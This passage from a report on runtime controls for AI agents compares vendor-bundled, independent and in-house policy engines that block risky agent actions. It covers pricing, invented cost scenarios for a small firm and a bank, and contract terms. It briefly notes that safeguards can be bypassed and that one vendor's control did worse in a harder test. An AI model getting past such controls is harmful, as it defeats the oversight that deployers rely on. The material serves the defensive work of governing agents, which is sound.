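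These objections count against a general duty to check everything, and against naming a gateway or a hook in a statute, but they are much weaker against a duty limited to a few serious, hard-to-reverse actions. The market access rule is a useful precedent because it specifies which orders brokers must stop and leaves the method to them. It has not prevented every failure. In 2012, when the rule was already in force, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The regulator later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

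A similar rule for agents could cover large payments, permanent deletion of data that other people depend on, and bulk transfers of personal data. It could require the deployer to show by testing that each kind of forbidden action has no effect, even when the policy engine has stopped. The vendor would have to provide a place to enforce the rule and disclose which actions bypass it, because a deployer cannot test a hosted agent properly without that information.

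## Should an organisation use its vendor's controls, buy independent ones or build its own?

A law of that kind would still leave deployers to choose the control. They can use one bundled by the company that supplies the agent or its platform, buy a product from an independent security company, or write their own software. A firm can also write and test the rules itself and let vendors supply the enforcement points. The choice depends largely on how many agent platforms the firm uses and which licences it already pays for.

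### What a bundled control does well

The company that runs an agent has information about it that outsiders may never get, including the whole conversation and sometimes the model's reasoning. An outside product receives only what the platform's hook passes on.

A bundled control is also quick to install and change. AWS, which sells AgentCore, argues that security and compliance teams can change the product's rules without touching the agent's code. When AWS updates its gateway, it has to keep the policies working, whereas a customer who had built their own connection would have to repair it themselves if the update broke it.

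Policy checks can cost very little. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* lists a charge of $0.000025 per check. In its example, a purchasing agent makes 500,000 tool calls a month, and checking them all costs $12.50.

Microsoft charges for some agent controls per person rather than per check. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs 13 August 2026* (2026), every customer with a Microsoft cloud subscription gets a list of its agents and audit logs, and can block or delete an agent. Controlling an agent's tools and detecting and blocking threats require an Agent 365 licence, which costs $15 per person per month. A firm without the licence can therefore shut down an entire agent, but can't use Agent 365 to block an individual email.

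Small firms should check whether controls described as "included" require another licence. Microsoft's list of free functions includes finding AI on employees' computers, but Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026), a guide to Microsoft's November announcements, notes that finding local agents through Defender requires Defender for Endpoint Plan 2.

### Where a bundled control falls short

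A bundled control usually can't block actions outside its platform. Microsoft is trying to extend its controls to agents on other platforms. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies would each get an identity in Entra, its identity system. The rollout is due to finish in December. Once an agent has an identity, administrators can revoke its access or apply some access policies to it, but the feature is in preview and its capabilities vary by platform. Revoking an agent's access would stop the retailer's leak but also the agent's other work.

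Rules written for one vendor's controls can be hard to move to another's. Amazon's customers are better off than most, because their rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language, and they can take the text elsewhere. But those rules refer to tools by their names on Amazon's gateway, and rules about earlier actions need the session history that Amazon collects. A new vendor would have to recreate both.

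A vendor that sells both the agent and the control also has an interest in reporting that the control works. Claude Code's auto mode did far better in Anthropic's experiment than in the harder test that BestHub described, so a buyer who had read only Anthropic's result would have overestimated how well it worked.

Finally, vendors can change their terms. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs 1 June 2026* (2026), certain Agent 365 features worked only for people who also had particular Microsoft licences. By 13 August, Microsoft required large customers to have its E5 package, or the cheaper E3 package plus two security suites, before they could license Agent 365 at all. In Microsoft's example, a company with 5,000 E3 and Copilot users can't license Agent 365 for any of them. Existing contracts stay valid until renewal, so a longer contract gives a customer more time before new terms apply.

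In *Microsoft Agent 365 a Promising Work in Progress*, Gartner analysts Goss, Martí and Wilson (2026) judged the product incomplete and advised buyers to defer purchases until its features matured. They wrote in March, before the product was released, so buyers should now check which gaps remain.

### The argument for independence

Orchid Security, which sells identity products, argues in The Hacker News that a company needs its own independent layer of control above the cloud platforms. Orchid says a cloud provider can supervise the agents on its own platform, but those agents call outside tools and pass tasks to agents that run elsewhere, so no single provider can enforce the company's rules along the whole route. It quotes Gartner in support. Zenity, which sells controls for agents in the cloud, in online services and on employees' computers, also argues for one system instead of "fragmented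 point controls".

Both companies profit if buyers accept this argument, but other evidence supports it. Firms do use several platforms, and the platforms' own documentation shows the limits of their controls. An independent control also makes it easier to change platforms, since the firm can keep its rules and replace only the connection. The control's maker has no agent of its own to defend, although it does have a reason to make the threats sound serious.

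An independent product still needs a point where it can intercept an agent's action before it happens. According to its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, Marquor sits between agents and their tools and works with any model or framework. Customers can run each rule in monitoring mode before it blocks anything. They install the enforcement points on their own server clusters, so Marquor suits agents whose traffic they can route through those points.

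For a hosted agent, an independent vendor depends on the platform's hook and inherits its limits, such as Copilot Studio's one-second deadline. Errico calls this reliance a significant trust assumption, which the other placements avoid. Orchid also warns about other independent designs, saying that gateways can become "both a bottleneck and a false comfort", because teams may bypass them, and that many standalone products mostly observe.

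The product also adds a security risk. To enforce the rule about customer data, it has to receive customer records and the text of emails, possibly from every platform the retailer uses. A breach at its supplier could expose more data than a breach of any single platform's control.

A specialist's independence may not last either. The security companies that have been buying specialists have a reason to keep supporting many platforms, but an agent platform that bought a specialist would have less reason to maintain the connections to its rivals. Even without a takeover, a specialist can become close to a platform company. Amazon sells Zenity's product through its own security service, according to AWS Marketplace's *Zenity AI Security & Governance Platform for Security Hub Extended*. This makes the product easier to buy, but it also gives Zenity a reason to stay on good terms with a company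 whose agents it checks.

List prices are high compared with Amazon's. AWS Marketplace offers EveGuard for $80,000 a year for up to 100,000 agent actions. A customer that used the whole allowance would pay 80 cents per action, or 32,000 times Amazon's charge for a policy check. Noma's platform is listed at $200,000 a year per unit, and the number of units depends on how much the customer wants to protect. The marketplace also lists the starter version of the Salt Agentic Security Platform at $250,000 for up to 100 million requests a month, and the Aizome Platform at $550,000 for 100 agents. Some of these products also find agents or test their security, and large customers usually negotiate. The pricing unit matters as much as the total, because splitting one big agent into ten small ones would greatly increase the bill for a firm that pays per agent but might barely change it for a firm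 that pays per request.

### What a firm gains by writing its own

The retailer knows things that no vendor does, such as which couriers it has under contract and that employees type addresses into order notes. It can write a control that uses those facts, let its auditors read all of the code, and avoid giving another supplier its customer data. Errico recommends putting the check inside the agent's code when a firm controls that code, needs detailed context and has engineers to maintain it.

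Such a control need not be large. The airline agents that Reddy and colleagues tested improved with just four short checks.

But one of those checks was nearly always wrong when it blocked a call, and the researchers found this only by auditing each check separately. A busy team might never do that audit. Developers who write and test the control for their own agent are also judging their own work, just as a platform vendor does.

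Microsoft reports that its customers had already patched together classifiers, validations and custom checks throughout their code. It objects that such rules are hard to audit, reuse and move when a team changes frameworks. The complaint is believable, even though Microsoft made it while announcing its own specification. For instance, a home-made gateway that relied on MCP's session IDs would have needed work after the July 2026 version removed them. Errico also advises against this approach for teams that have little engineering capacity or whose framework changes quickly.

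### Owning the rules and borrowing the enforcement

A firm can avoid some of these costs by dividing the work. It writes the rules, defines its data labels and keeps the test cases, while the vendors pause each action until there is a decision, then enforce it. Errico describes a version for firms with both their own agents and hosted ones, in which code inside the firm's agents and hooks on the vendors' servers query a single policy engine. Errico requires the customer to keep control of the policy and its data, even if somebody else runs the engine.

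The retailer would keep the rule about customer data in one file and the list of couriers under contract in another. The engine would receive a proposed email from any platform with a suitable hook and return a verdict. If a platform had its own control but no hook for external engines, the retailer would translate the rule into that platform's language and run the same tests on the translated version.

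The test cases may be the most portable part of a control. A test that sends a customer's address and then checks the courier's inbox doesn't depend on the rule language, the engine or the vendor. A retailer with good tests can start with a bundled control, switch later, and find out within a day or so whether the translated rules still work. If it has only the rules in a vendor's console, it has to work out what each rule was for.

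Open-source software makes the arrangement practical for a firm with some engineers. Open Policy Agent or Cedar can serve as the engine, and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can connect it to common frameworks. Microsoft says the toolkit has more than 9,500 automated tests, which is more than most firms would write for their own code. However, the tests do not cover a firm's own rules, and the toolkit relies heavily on one maintainer.

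An open-source package cannot add a missing hook to a vendor's product. If a shared engine fails and every platform blocks by default, all of the firm's agents stop at once, so somebody has to be on call to repair it. A firm with nobody to do that could pay a vendor to run the engine and still own the rules.

Frontier, a research firm that advises technology executives, recommends that buyers choose "a control architecture before buying a console". This means deciding where each platform's actions will pause for checking and which software will allow or block them, and only then comparing products. Frontier adds that a control can destroy the value it should protect if it makes every legitimate action slow or expensive. This is a reason not to check harmless internal actions, even if the engine could.

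### What organisations have chosen so far

Surveys suggest that firms do not want to depend on a single vendor. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported on a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises. The median firm used three agent platforms, and only 15% used just one. Asked what would mainly control their agents by the end of 2026, they answered:

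| Main control system | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| A hybrid | 53% |
| A service run by the model's provider | 14% |
| Their own software | 13% |
| An outside platform independent of the model providers | 11% |

The sample is small, these answers cover the coordination of agents in general, not only rules that block actions, and "hybrid" could describe many different arrangements. Still, the firms rated their current platforms 4.17 out of 5, so dissatisfaction alone does not explain their preference for a mixture. About two-thirds planned to change platforms within a year, which makes portable rules more useful than they would be if firms rarely switched.

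The survey's questions about spending are closer to runtime control. To stop agents from running up large bills, 30% of firms relied on limits built into the platform and 25% had built their own gateway. Another 21% only read the records afterwards, so they had no way to enforce a limit. Firms are therefore already split between bundled and home-made controls for a fairly simple rule.

A much larger survey, reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), is less helpful for this choice. It found that 87% of 3,600 decision-makers saw a gap in how their organisations approve and control AI, but that complaint is too broad to show which type of control works best. Orchid cites a 2025 survey by Team8, a company that invests in security start-ups, in which two-thirds of firms were building agents in-house. No bundled product covers those agents automatically, so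 the firms will need a control for them, but they don't have to build it themselves.

Accounts of single failures, such as Crane's about PocketOS, show how an action gets past a safeguard, but not what it costs to run a control for years or to replace one. Firms rarely publish those costs, so a buyer has to estimate them.

### A firm of 200 people with one platform

The two cases below are invented. The licence prices are public unless marked as assumptions, and the hours are guesses that a reader can replace. Both cases assume that:

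- staff time costs $100 an hour, so a full-time engineer costs $200,000 a year
- writing or changing a rule takes four hours, and testing it on one platform takes another four
- one action in twenty gets past every control, for instance through a script
- platforms charge nothing extra for the use of their hooks

The first firm has 200 employees, all of whom use agents on Microsoft's platform and already have E5 licences. The agents make 8,000 tool calls a month. The firm starts with 10 rules and makes 10 changes a year, so it writes or rewrites 40 rules over three years.

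A bundled control takes 80 hours to set up, and an independent one takes 160 because the firm has to vet the supplier. The independent product costs the same as EveGuard, whose yearly allowance just covers the firm's 96,000 calls. Building a control takes 800 hours, and maintaining it takes another 30 hours a month.

| Over three years | Bundled | Independent | Built in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | $108,000 | $240,000 | None |
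| Set-up and upkeep | $8,000 | $16,000 | $188,000 |
| Writing and testing rules | $32,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Total | $148,000 | $288,000 | $220,000 |
| Actions covered | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Staff time to change a rule | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |

The bundled control is the firm's best choice, provided that it can express all ten rules. An independent product or one built in-house would cover nothing more, because either would rely on Copilot Studio's hook, which Microsoft still labels a preview.

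The result depends heavily on Microsoft's licence terms. Building becomes cheaper if the bundled option costs more than $25 per person per month. If the firm had E3 instead of E5, it would also need the Defender Suite, which Microsoft lists at $12 per person per month, and the Purview Suite. If the Purview Suite costs the same, the two would add $172,800 over three years, making the bundled control the most expensive option at $320,800. Only part of that addition should count as the cost of controlling agents, since the suites also protect computers and documents. Many firms of this size have Microsoft's Business Premium package instead. Microsoft does not formally require these firms to have the suites, but it states that they need the small-business versions to unlock Agent 365's functions.

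The number of licences matters even more. According to one answer in Microsoft's August document, the only people who need licences are those who lend their own access to an agent and those who own, sponsor or manage an agent that has its own access. According to another, anybody who interacts with an agent that uses the paid functions needs one too. If licences for ten owners were enough, they would cost $5,400 over three years instead of $108,000. The firm should get written confirmation from Microsoft of who needs a licence before it buys.

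Upgrading everyone from E5 to E7, which includes Agent 365, makes sense only if the firm also wants Copilot and the other extras. Microsoft lists E5 at $51.45 and E7 at $90.45 per person per month, both without Teams, so the upgrade would cost this firm $280,800 over three years.

Using Amazon's platform would avoid the licensing problem. The policy checks and gateway calls would cost 24 cents a month, or less than $9 over three years. Nearly all of the cost would be the $40,000 of staff time to set up the control and write and test its rules.

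### A bank with four platforms and its own agents

The bank runs agents on four platforms, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, and has also built agents of its own. Each of these five groups of agents makes 2 million tool calls a month. Three of the platforms let an outside policy engine decide on each call. The fourth can block calls by the agents running on it but has no hook for an outside engine. The bank starts with 50 rules and makes 50 changes a year, so it writes or rewrites rules 200 times over three years.

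The bank has four options:

- Bundled: it uses each platform's own control and leaves its own agents unchecked. It needs Agent 365 for 4,000 people who already have E5, and 800 hours to set everything up. The two unnamed platforms charge as little as Amazon does.
- Independent: it buys three units at Noma's list price and spends 2,000 hours connecting the product to its own agents and the three platforms with hooks.
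- Built in-house: four full-time engineers write and run a control that reaches the same four groups.
- Mixed: two engineers run an open-source engine for those four groups, and the bank translates its rules for the fourth platform's bundled control.

| Over three years | Bundled | Independent | Built in-house | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and charges | $2.17m | $1.80m | None | $0.01m |
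| Set-up and engineers | $0.08m | $0.20m | $2.40m | $1.20m |
| Writing and testing rules | $0.64m | $0.40m | $0.40m | $0.56m |
| Total | $2.89m | $2.40m | $2.80m | $1.77m |
| Actions covered | 76% | 76% | 76% | 95% |
| Staff time to change a rule | 32 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | 28 hours |

Of the five groups, the bundled controls miss only the bank's own agents, while the independent and home-made controls miss only the fourth platform. The percentage of actions covered is therefore a poor measure of risk. The bundled controls and the independent product both cover 76%, but if the bank's own agents make payments and the fourth platform only books meetings, the independent product protects the bank much better.

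A shared set of rules reduces the time spent writing rules, but the bank still has to test each rule wherever it applies. A change takes 32 hours with bundled controls on four platforms and 20 hours with one shared rule for four groups.

The mixed arrangement is cheapest here partly because its cost is based on a guess that two engineers can run it. With three engineers it would cost about as much as the independent product, and with four it would cost $2.97 million, more than any other option. A bank should therefore try the open-source connections on one or two platforms before committing to them.

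The comparison depends most on the assumption that hooks are free. If Microsoft required an Agent 365 licence for every employee whose agents used its hook, the three options that rely on an outside or in-house engine would each cost another $2.16 million. The mixed arrangement would then cost $3.93 million, and bundled controls would be the cheapest at $2.89 million. A platform can therefore make independent controls more expensive than its own by charging for its hook, even if it keeps the hook open.

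The answer changes again if the bank already has Agent 365 as part of E7, because the extra cost of bundled controls then falls to $0.73 million. Adding one engineer to build and run checks for the bank's own agents would bring the total to $1.49 million and the coverage to 95%. This is cheaper than the mixed arrangement, but each rule would exist in five versions and take 40 hours to change. If new fraud schemes forced the bank to change its rules every week, it might reasonably pay more for the shared engine.

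### Contract terms that keep a change possible

Errico suggests that customers include the requirements for vendors' hooks in their contracts. A 200-person firm will rarely persuade Microsoft to change its standard terms, but it can read them, avoid a long commitment and keep copies of its own rules. A bank has more room to negotiate. The first term below summarises Errico's requirements, and the rest address the risks described above.

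- The vendor waits for the customer's verdict before each action, carries it out, supplies the agreed context and records, and can block actions when the policy service fails.
- The vendor lists any tools that the hook does not cover and gives notice before it adds another.
- The customer can still verify the signatures on its records after the contract ends.
- The customer may connect any policy service to the hook, including a competitor's. The contract fixes the price of doing so, along with any other licences it requires, through at least one renewal.
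- The customer owns its rules, labels, lists and test cases, and can export them at any time in a documented format, together with the descriptions of tools that the rules rely on.
- The vendor gives 90 days' notice of changes to the hook, the rule language or the verdicts. The customer can repeat its acceptance test and leave without penalty if the control no longer passes.
- If another company buys the vendor, the vendor must keep supporting the platforms the customer uses for a fixed period, such as two years, or let the customer leave with a refund.
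- The vendor may use the customer's records only to provide the control, must store them in agreed regions, and must delete them when the customer leaves.

The contract should also let the old and new controls overlap. According to the AWS Marketplace listing for Noma, a customer's access expires if the contract ends without a renewal or replacement. A bank whose replacement was still untested when its contract ended would have to stop its agents or run them unchecked. It should negotiate the right to extend the old contract month by month, for perhaps six months, at the same price. During that time, the new control can record its verdicts without enforcing them, and staff can investigate each case where the two controls' verdicts differ.

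An export clause is only useful if the exported rules work somewhere else. Once a year, the bank could load them into a second engine, run its test cases and record how many hours it takes to fix the rules that fail. If the fixes take two days, the bank can credibly threaten to leave when the vendor raises the renewal price.
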